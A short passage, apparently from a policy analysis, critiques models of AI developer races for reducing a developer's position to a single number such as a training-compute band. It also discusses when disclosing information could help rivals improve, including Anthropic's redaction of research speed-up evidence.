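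All the models also reduce a developer's position to a single number or a simple choice. A training-compute band reveals much less than a developer's overall position, because methods, data and staff also affect capability. Rivals that can already estimate a model's compute aren't in the private-information condition, so coarse reporting can't give its full benefit, if it has any.

These models also leave out the possibility that disclosed information teaches a rival how to improve, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence about its research speed-up. That argument for secrecy doesn't depend on whether the race is decisive or how close the companies are, but it hardly applies to a single total such as training compute.
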